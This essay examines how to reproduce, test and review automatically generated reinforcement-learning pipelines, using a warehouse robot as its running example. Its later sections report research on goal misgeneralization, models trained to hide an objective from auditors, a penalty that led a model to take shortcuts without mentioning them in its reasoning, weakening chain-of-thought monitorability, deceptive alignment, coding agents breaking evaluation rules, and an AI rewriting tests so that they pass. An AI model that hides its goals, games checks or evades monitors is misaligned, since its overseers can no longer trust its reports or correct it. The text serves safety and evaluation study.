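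Patterson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of interval. A *confidence interval* shows how precisely the experimenter knows the average, and it shrinks towards zero with more runs. A *tolerance interval* covers a chosen share of individual agents, say 90%, and it stays wide if the agents' performance really differs. A company that retrains its robot for every new warehouse should look at the tolerance interval, because each warehouse gets a single agent, which may perform better or worse than average.

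An agent that came from a lucky seed may still be good, and a company that will use only that agent can check this by testing it on new trips. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) separates variation between evaluations from variation between training runs for language-model agents by evaluating one trained model twice and also repeating the training.

### Why the winner of a search looks too good

Suppose a search tests 240 designs for the robot, as many as each island tested in the evolutionary search by Sygkounas and colleagues, and runs each design with five seeds. Suppose also that the designs are equally good, each completing 70% of trips on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. The average of five runs then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ points.

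Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed. The chance that one design's error is below $z$ standard errors is $\Phi(z)$, the normal distribution function, so the chance that all 240 are below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{240}$. This reaches one half at $z \approx 2.76$, so the luckiest design is as likely as not to be at least that far above its true value. The expected value of the largest error is

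$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 240\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{239}\,dz \approx 2.81,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The winner is therefore expected to score about $70 + 2.8 \times 4.5 \approx 83\%$, although no design is better than any other. With 10 candidates the bias would be about 1.5 standard errors, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

If the designs' true success rates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose those rates also have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The winner's expected score would then be about 18 points above the average design's, and half of that lead would be luck. The bias also shrinks if the candidates' errors are correlated, for example because they share seeds and most of their code.

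Retraining the winning design with fresh seeds removes the bias because the luck in the new runs is unrelated to the luck that made it win. In the first example, its expected score drops back to 70%. This works only if the reviewer chooses one design beforehand and ignores its old scores. Retraining the top ten and reporting the best of them would bring back a smaller bias. Patterson and colleagues add that the new runs give a fair estimate for the chosen design, but that the search may have missed a better one.

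In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), the best settings that one search program found for the Acrobot task performed more than four times worse on unseen seeds. According to the study, it is also almost impossible to tell which seeds other researchers used for tuning. The reviewer should therefore draw new seeds at random after receiving the final code.

### How many runs a difference needs

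Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the generated pipeline beats a baseline. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (its resemblance to the 2.8 above is a coincidence). Solving for $n$ gives

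$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2} \quad \text{runs of each pipeline.}$$

For the robot, with $s = 10$ points:

| True difference in trips completed | Runs of each pipeline |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs required. The number in the first row is too low, because the formula treats $s$ as known and four runs can't estimate it well. Even with five trial runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the estimate, which would raise the required number about eightfold. Using the same seeds for both pipelines can reduce the number if a seed that makes the task hard for one also makes it hard for the other.

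### Asking the generator again

Results usually vary most when the generator starts from nothing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times each under identical conditions. They measured AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

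Retraining a finished program from its saved code changed the score by about 0.0002. Two fresh runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average, more than 70 times as much. The typical standard deviation within one combination (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations using the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the formula above, telling two agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

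Making a few attempts still helped produce a good program. Keeping the best rule-abiding result from three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081. This is a sensible way to use a generator, provided the final score comes from data that wasn't used to choose the program.

How much the runs vary depends on the task. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 made four attempts at each of six scientific problems. On a problem involving images of Mars, all four improvements were between 44% and 48% and came mostly from switching to a stronger existing network. On a problem about power flow in electricity grids, the improvements were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. Only the two runs with the larger improvements found an unusual way to reformulate the training objective. The most original designs may therefore be the hardest to reproduce.

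Conclusions vary between runs, as scores do. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents decide three times whether the same financial data supported a claim. For three frontier models, all three answers matched in 70% to 85% of cases.

Identical prompts can produce different output even with random sampling turned off. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, but small rounding differences can change which word that is. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions and hence the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports this explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. One changed word in a plan can then lead the generator to a different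 design. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason and colleagues, 2026) examined 60,000 runs of software agents and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and that the variation persisted at temperature zero.

More precise arithmetic reduces the problem without guaranteeing identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software whose output doesn't depend on the batch, though it runs more slowly, and which engineers have extended to reinforcement learning. Both remedies require control over the machine that runs the model. Someone who uses a hosted model usually can't even tell which build produced the output. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names in their study, but the providers could have changed the underlying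 builds without leaving a record.

If the provider withdraws the model, a team can no longer repeat the generation. Access can be a problem even sooner. Wang and colleagues had to exclude four papers from their benchmark because the experiments needed closed models. A team that expects to repeat the generation years later should use a model whose weights it can store. Otherwise it should keep the model's full replies, so that a reviewer can at least replay the commands and check whether they produce the same pipeline.

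Failing to regenerate a pipeline isn't a reason to reject it. Even if only one attempt in four finds a good design, that design can pass every test with fresh seeds. The failure matters to someone who plans to use the generator for the next robot and expects a similar result.

### Faults that reproduce perfectly

The robot that collects points by parking on the waypoint will do so on any machine, and probably with most seeds. If the generator trained on the test rooms, retraining on the same rooms will produce the same inflated score. In ReproBridge's notation, each fault is part of the specified experiment and therefore part of $\mu$, so someone can reproduce it exactly, with $D = 0$.

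In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for instance by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka obtained every score by rerunning the delivered code themselves, so the rule-breaking results had all been reproduced. Even the legitimate programs kept only about a third of their gain over the starting code on flights from the following year.

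### A reproduction protocol

The reviewer should check the reward, the observations and the test data first, since there is little point in spending computing time on a result that is already invalid. After that:

1. Write down the score, the baseline, the smallest improvement that would matter and the largest affordable number of runs. Record a fingerprint of every file, so that nobody can change the pipeline between tests.
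2. Rerun the saved code twice on one machine with the original seed. If the two runs differ from each other, look for randomness that the seed doesn't control. If they agree with each other but not with the original, look for a missing file or a difference in hardware or software. Stop here if the gap is large and nobody can explain it.
3. Test the delivered agent on new trips. This result applies to that agent only.
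4. Draw new seeds and train the pipeline and the baseline ten times each. Use these runs only to estimate the standard deviation.
5. Calculate $n$ from the formula. If it exceeds the budget, stop and record that the budget is too small to settle the question.
6. Train both pipelines $n$ times with another set of new seeds. Count failed runs as failures; don't replace them. If the company will retrain the robot regularly and a 5% failure rate would matter, use at least 59 runs.
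7. Compare the averages once, after the last run. Accept the improvement if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. Otherwise record that the improvement did not reproduce, and stop.
8. Regenerate the pipeline only if someone intends to rely on the generator again. Fix the number of attempts in advance and report all of them.

The stopping rule in step 7 forbids adding a few more seeds when the result is close. If there is no real difference, a reviewer who tests for significance after every 20% of the runs and stops at the first significant result will still find a difference about 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

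Suppose the search reported that the robot completes 90% of its trips. The standard deviation across runs is 10 points and an improvement of 10 points would matter, so the generated pipeline and the baseline each get 16 runs. The generated pipeline averages 78% and the baseline 66%. The improvement reproduced, with a difference of 12 points and a confidence interval from about 5 to 19. However, the pipeline's documentation should list the completion rate as 78% rather than the 90% from the search.

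## Predicting what the trained agent will do

A result that replicates with new seeds still covers only the conditions tested. A company that deploys the robot also needs to know what it will do when a chair is on the waypoint or somebody has moved the dock. The designer of a hand-built pipeline could tell the company what the robot had practised on and which shortcuts might have increased its reward. With a generated pipeline there may be nobody to ask, which makes it harder to choose good tests and to judge how much to trust a test that finds no problems.

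### How much the algorithm determines

Training takes a learning rule, a reward function, data and a seed, and returns a policy:

$$\pi = \mathrm{Train}(\text{rule},\ \text{reward},\ \text{data},\ \text{seed}).$$

The data are the agent's experiences, which depend on the environment, the observations and the available actions. The argument about what a reader can learn from these inputs has five steps:

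1. Together the inputs fix the policy, at least when the software and hardware are deterministic. But nobody can work out the weights by reading. Someone has to run the training.
2. The reward function rates only what the agent does during training. Two policies that act alike in every training room earn the same return, however differently they would act elsewhere.
3. Which of those policies comes out depends on the rule, the network and the seed in ways that nobody can yet calculate.
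4. A reader who understands every line therefore can't deduce what the robot will do in a new situation.
5. The same reader can still rule out some behaviours and list others that training would have rewarded equally. That list shows what to test.

Suppose that in every training room the dock is in a corner, under a lamp and against a blue wall. Policies that drive to the dock, the corner, the lamp or the wall would all earn full reward. A reviewer can distinguish these policies with one test room that has the four things in four different places. A reviewer who can read the code that generates the rooms will find the coincidence in minutes, but one who has only the robot won't know which of the many possible cues in the camera image always appeared together.

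| Part of the pipeline | What a reader can learn from it | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A policy without memory can't react to anything missing from its input | Two situations that differ only in the missing item |
| Actions | The robot can't drive faster than the highest speed command allows | Braking distance at that speed |
| Reward function | Which unintended behaviours pay as well as the intended one | Starting positions that make those behaviours easy |
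| Room generator | Which cues always accompany the dock | Rooms that separate the cues |
| Learning rule | What the updates favour, such as DF-CWP-CP's credit for influential actions | Drives close to obstacles |

The limits set by the observations and actions are certain, provided the code matches the robot. Everything else in the table is a hypothesis that only a test can confirm.

### A goal that nobody wrote down

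In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained how a policy could come to pursue something other than its reward. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A learning rule is an optimiser because it searches through possible network weights, but the network it produces usually isn't one. They compare such a network to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching, because a person did the searching when designing it.

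A network could, however, learn to plan. It might predict where several routes lead and pick the best, which would require some criterion for "best". Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. They call the learning rule the *base optimiser* and its criterion, which is generally the expected return, the *base objective*. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

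In one example, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either a door or a red object. The reward function no longer has any influence because training is over, and only what the network learned determines the agent's actions.

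They call the gap between what people want and the base objective the *outer* alignment problem. The bonus for standing on the waypoint was a failure of this kind. The *inner* alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and even a flawless reward function doesn't close it.

The small network that steers the robot may well contain no search. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. Even without search, a policy that has merely learned to turn towards red will end up at the wrong object. A reviewer can describe such cases without settling what happens inside the network by using Hubinger and colleagues' term *behavioural objective*, the goal that an agent's behaviour appears to optimise. Internal planning would make the problem worse, since the agent could pursue the wrong goal skilfully in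 situations it had never met.

In automated reinforcement learning, the learning rule is normally itself the product of a search. Hubinger and colleagues call a system that produces optimisers a *meta-optimiser*, but mostly leave this case aside. The search selects a rule by its score, and the rule then determines the agent's weights. People who write a rule by hand usually have some idea of why it should work. When a search selects the rule, researchers may know only that its agents did well on the search tasks.

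Suppose a search compares rules only in rooms where a lamp hangs over the dock. A lamp is easier to recognise than a dock, so agents that commit early to the easiest cue would learn faster, and the search would select the rule that produces them. Agents later trained with that rule would tend to settle on easy cues, even with a sound reward function. This is a conjecture, and a search that included rooms with the lamp elsewhere would be less likely to favour such a rule. A reader can at least check a written formula for terms that make the agent commit early or keep its choices varied, whereas only experiments could reveal such a tendency in DiscoRL.

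### Capable agents that pursue the wrong thing

Experiments soon produced agents that behaved like the one in the red-door maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels so that agents learn general skills. In one game, agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, clearing the obstacles on the way. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and in levels with plenty of them, the agents kept collecting more than they needed.

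Procgen's varied levels didn't prevent this because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that more diverse training, such as moving the coin in some levels, could reduce the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) summarises the definition of goal misgeneralization: a policy that earned a high reward in training earns a low one in a changed environment, where it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. This can happen if the training environments aren't diverse enough or if a proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not later.

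An agent that becomes incompetent in new conditions has a different problem, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization. Better predictions will help a robot that crashes in unfamiliar rooms because it predicts its own movements badly, but if the robot plans its way smoothly to the lamp instead of its intended destination, they will only make it reach the lamp more reliably. Both failures lower the completion rate by the same amount, so a reviewer should also record where the failed trips ended.

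Later work shows that the training objective affects how easily an agent can keep a wrong goal through training. Suppose docking is worth 10 points and the lamp hangs away from the dock in 1% of the training rooms. A policy that drives to the lamp averages 9.9 points, and one that drives to the dock averages 10. Training that gets within 1% of the best possible average could stop at either policy.

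An alternative is to look at the *regret* in each room $e$, meaning how far the policy falls short of the best possible return there:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, e) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', e) - J(\pi, e).$$

The lamp policy has zero regret in 99% of the rooms and a regret of 10 in the rest. Training that minimises the *largest* expected regret has to account for those remaining rooms, however rare they are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum regret. In tests on generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn environments pursued wrong goals. Current regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

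If the generator wrote code that always hangs the lamp over the dock, the lamp policy has zero regret in every room, and no choice of objective will help. So a reviewer should read both the code that creates the rooms and the code that decides how often each kind appears.

### Searching for a goal that someone hid

In those experiments the researchers knew which cue to move. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an unwanted goal without being told what it was. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a learned reward model and not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model. Depending on their access, they could use behavioural tests, analysis of the model's internals and searches through the training data.

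Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model and had neither its training data nor its weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. That is plausible, since the data showed what the model had learned from, but the failed team lacked both data and weights, so its result can't show how much each contributed. This is still a good reason to keep a generated pipeline's training data as well as its code.

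Four teams and one model can't support many conclusions about methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

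The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

Tools that examine the model's internals did worse than that. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess. One tool meant to make the target more honest lowered success across all models to 22.3%. Useful evidence wasn't enough for the agent to succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

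How a model learned a behaviour affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. With the text-completion tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups were the same size, so the rate for models that had learned from demonstrations was about 31%.

A clean audit is weaker evidence when the audit catches fewer hidden behaviours. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 1.6% if the audit catches 85% of them, but only to 7.1% if it catches 31%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the model was trained can't tell which detection rate applies. Real faults may also be easier or harder to find than ones researchers planted.

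### A penalty that changed the evidence

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers rely on this text, called the *chain of thought*, to learn what a model is doing. The robot's policy produces no such text, but the generator does, as do trained agents that are language models, like those in EvoTrainer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26%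 more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut can favor taking the shortcut silently. Suppose a model earns 10 points when its program passes the tests and loses 5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that passes 60% of the time earns 6 points on average. A shortcut that always passes earns 5 if the model mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut would earn 10. The penalty therefore gives the model a reason to stay silent, while the silent shortcut still scores higher than honest work.

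If the 26% increase is a fair measure of shortcuts overall, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. Those the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A reviewer would have reported a modest improvement by counting only the shortcuts the model admitted, or a large one by searching for suspicious words.

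Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The cause was one detail in the training code, which determined what text the penalty covered. Someone could find it by listing every input to the reward function, but if they read only the model's reasoning, they would have seen fewer signs of the problem as it got worse.

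Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had warned that this kind of evidence could be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Besides accidental penalties, the evidence can also be threatened by models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their reasoning contains. OpenAI studied both abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what their reasoning contains. Both measures are imperfect, but based on them, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

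The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, expected the same. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight would likely change. By December, the institute's tests of unreleased models had confirmed part of the forecast. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models do more without visible reasoning and have more control over what that reasoning shows, and other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading it.

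A model's developer may not know about such properties either. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control over its reasoning, but the benchmark that measures this didn't exist when Google released the model. A generator's run log is still worth reading because an admission is strong evidence. The absence of an admission is weaker evidence than it used to be. Outside reviewers usually can't tell how much weaker, because they can't see the relevant training details.

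### What a run of clean tests can bound

Tests of behaviour avoid this problem because they don't depend on any explanation. If the robot fails on a share $p$ of trips, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trips without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

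After 3,000 trips without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%, or about one trip in a thousand. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trips would be less than 5%.

| Trips without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This strong result holds for any policy, including one trained with a rule that nobody can read. Whether it is strong enough depends on the use. If a hundred robots each made 50 trips a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean an average of five failures a day. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million trips would require about three million trips without a failure.

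It also matters whether the trips are independent. If the company ran its 3,000 trips in 20 rooms, and failures depend mainly on the layout, it has tested only 20 layouts. Seeing no failures in 20 rooms is compatible with the robot failing in up to 14% of rooms.

Finally, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If a chair is on the waypoint in 2% of real trips but never was in the tests, the robot could fail on all of those trips. The limit on its overall failure rate would then be about 2.1%, and more test trips without a chair could not bring it below 2%.

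A capable agent might be able to distinguish tests from real use. Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues the base objective only as a means to some other end. It could behave differently once training or testing ended, in which case its behaviour in tests would not be representative of its behaviour in use. This seems far-fetched for a network that steers two wheels, but it is more relevant to language-model agents, which can often tell from their instructions or files what kind of setting they are in.

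### Could testing replace reading?

Someone might argue that enough behavioural testing makes it unnecessary to inspect the design. Tests directly measure the trained policy, which is what controls the robot in the warehouse. Reading the design has a poor record by comparison, as Booth and colleagues' grid experiment showed, and it can't reveal whether the company's robot came from a good seed or a bad one. AuditBench also gives this argument some support, since its most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals.

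Much of this is right. A reviewer deciding about one robot in one warehouse would usually do better with data from 3,000 realistic trips than with the source code. Finding no faults in the code would not justify a figure like 0.1% for the robot's failure rate.

But the reply holds only if the tester already knows which conditions matter. Langosco and colleagues' agents would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place. The researchers knew where to move it because they knew how the training levels were built. The auditors in AuditBench had no such information. They knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, but with ordinary chat they missed it in almost two thirds of their runs.

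Test results also apply only to the policy that was tested. If the company retrains the robot for another warehouse, it has to repeat the 3,000 trips with the new policy. Facts learned from reading the code, such as that the robot has no input that would reveal a person on the route, remain true for every policy trained with the same observations.

Reading also makes the same number of tests more informative. Suppose a person stands in the robot's way on one trip in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 trips would include about three such encounters, and even if all three went well, the robot could still fail in up to 63% of encounters. A reviewer who had read the room generator and found that people almost never appeared in training would stage encounters. If 1,000 staged encounters and 2,000 ordinary trips all went well, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 0.3% for encounters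 and rise only from 0.1% to 0.15% for ordinary trips.

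## Deciding who reads, who approves and who is answerable

A company learns which tests to run by reading the generated pipeline, but someone needs time to read it. A company that trains one robot a year can have an engineer read everything, but one whose generator produces several pipelines a week has to decide which parts a person reads, who may approve the rest, and who is answerable when an unread part fails.

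### More code than people can read

The best measurements of this problem come from ordinary software. Code review used to keep pace because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026). AI agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. At Meta, the amount of code in each change rose by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, as Houck reports in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026). That works out to about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and reviewers in some large groups have thousands of changes pending.

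The increase has been steeper at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes in Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a person spent ten minutes on each change, Anthropic would have needed about 50 full-time reviewers in May and 625 in September.

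### The case against reading every line

Addy Osmani, an engineer who discloses that he helps build an AI coding tool, once advised programmers to review every generated line. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now argues that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that this person needn't read each line. How soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks missed.

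Mistakes are harder to reverse on a robot than on a website, because a web team can often restore yesterday's version in minutes but nobody can undo a collision.

Human reviewers also catch fewer faults than people tend to assume. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% were about defects. Anthropic later examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site and concluded that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. Osmani writes that most of these bugs had got past careful people who were looking directly at the change.

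The Claude Code team has acted on this argument. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the code. More agents then look for bugs and security problems, and a classifier determines whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by over 40%.

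That is a good result, but it proves less than it seems to. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team still reversed 20% more changes than before. A reversal also happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The figures come from Wang, Osmani and a third colleague, who are describing their own team.

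The programmer William Martin goes further in *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026), adopting "I will not read a line of this code" as a working rule while admitting that it isn't safe to stop reading. In place of reading, fixed rules block predictable faults before the code goes in, models other than the one that wrote the code check it, and an automatic loop repeats the review until the findings are dealt with.

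Martin still writes the requirements, which the agents never decide, and personally tests the finished program. For a service that reports football scores, this means checking whether the scores match the live game, whether replies arrive within 200 milliseconds and whether any passwords leak.

Martin's method carries over to the robot only in part, because it suits failures that show up quickly and do little harm. A company could define a completed trip and watch the robot make some without opening the code. But while a score service that works on Sunday afternoon will mostly work that evening, a robot that fails on one trip in a thousand will probably look perfect in twenty demonstrations.

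### What a team loses when it stops reading

In *Comprehension debt*, Osmani also makes one of the better arguments for the other side, which is that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought to specify. For example, no programmer would think to test that an item on a screen doesn't turn completely transparent when the user drags it. Osmani also describes an AI that changes how a program works and then updates hundreds of tests to match. All the tests pass, and only a person who understands the program can tell whether the tests should have changed.

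The Microsoft figure also supports this side. If 14% of review comments concerned defects, the other 86% had other purposes, such as teaching, sharing context or suggesting a better approach. A team that hands review to agents because they find bugs well replaces only the smaller part of what review did. Martin accepts that this is a real loss, since people used review to learn the code and keep up with what their colleagues were building.

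John Allspaw, who studies how engineers handle failures, objects to splitting code review into functions at all. His *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026) responds to an article that lists four functions: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping people aware of changes. The article argues that agents can perform all four, so human review is no longer necessary. Allspaw replies that when an experienced engineer reads a change and says "I don't understand this", the confusion is itself the finding. A language model can always process the code, so it never gives that signal.

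In reinforcement learning, for example, the published description of CG-FPD, an evolved learning rule, can't account for the rule's success on MountainCar. A person who is baffled by this has found a gap in the description, but an automated reviewer might well have produced a fluent explanation instead.

There is limited evidence that people lose skill when they stop reading generated algorithms. daily.dev's *Comprehension debt* summarizes an Anthropic study in which engineers who used AI assistance scored 17% lower on comprehension tests than those who didn't. This result makes the worry plausible, but the study didn't measure the effect of giving up review.

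The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Osmani and Martin both want a person to decide what the software is for and to own the release. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) suggests that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems, which fits both positions. The two sides still disagree about how much of the code between the requirements and the release a person has to understand, and the answer probably differs from one part of a pipeline to another.

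### Where detailed human direction paid off

*Aligning Autoresearch*, the paper by Li and colleagues that introduced HackBench, includes an experiment relevant to where a person's time is most useful. It uses AutoBenchmark, a system in which an agent must create a benchmark for other research agents. The agent chooses an ability to test, collects source material, writes ten tasks with reference solutions and revises them over ten rounds. After each round, two models attempt the tasks and a language model checks the benchmark for faults, such as impossible tasks. A low score for the two models therefore means a harder benchmark that still passed the checks.

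To vary how much a person contributed, the team gave the agent no direction, a single sentence of intent, or a detailed specification with a hand-picked list of sources. These are the solvers' scores on a benchmark about whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. In the first row, the agent picked its own subject.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
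|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Nemotron and Opus 5 took no part in the revision loop, so the agent couldn't have tailored the tasks to their weaknesses. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the one-sentence brief lowered scores by up to 13.8 points. Across both benchmarks and the first three models, detailed direction lowered scores by 28 to 46.5 points compared with no direction. Opus 5 was less affected on the second benchmark, where its score fell from 90.7 with the one-sentence brief to 84.4 with the full specification.

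In a further test, a person gave the agent advice partway through. The agent was building tasks about bugs that silently make training worse, and after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two, and one copy got three instructions: to give the solver a job that takes hours, to use complete files instead of excerpts, and to grade by testing how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark ended at 64.2 with this advice and 88.1 without it.

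In the weak-to-strong study, agents made rapid progress from deliberately vague starting directions, but a server scored every attempt. AutoBenchmark's agents had to work out what was worth measuring. This suggests that people should spend their effort on defining success in detail. For the robot, the equivalent of the one-sentence brief is "Reach the dock by way of the waypoint without hurting anyone." A detailed version would state what counts as crossing the waypoint, list the starting positions and include reports of near misses from the actual warehouse.

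The experiment provides limited evidence about safety because it measured how difficult a benchmark was, and a difficult benchmark can still miss every hazard. Only one run was done without direction, and each solver attempted each of the ten tasks once per round. The detailed condition combined instructions with sources, so it is unclear which helped more. Muse Spark 1.1 also built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the quality. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

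### A reading order

A reviewer with limited hours should start where an unnoticed fault would do the most damage. Let $p$ be the chance that a part of the pipeline has a serious fault, $m$ the chance that every other check misses it, $c$ the cost if it goes into use and $h$ the hours it takes to read. If the reader would find the fault, each hour of reading saves on average

$$v = \frac{p\,m\,c}{h}.$$

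The numbers below are invented for the robot, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

| Part | $p$ | $m$ | $c$ | $h$ | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluator | 10% | 90% | $200,000 | 2 | $9,000 |
| 2. Reward and observations | 20% | 50% | $200,000 | 3 | $6,700 |
| 3. Permissions | 5% | 60% | $300,000 | 2 | $4,500 |
| 4. Learning rule | 20% | 10% | $200,000 | 8 | $500 |
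| 5. Remaining code | 30% | 10% | $50,000 | 40 | $38 |

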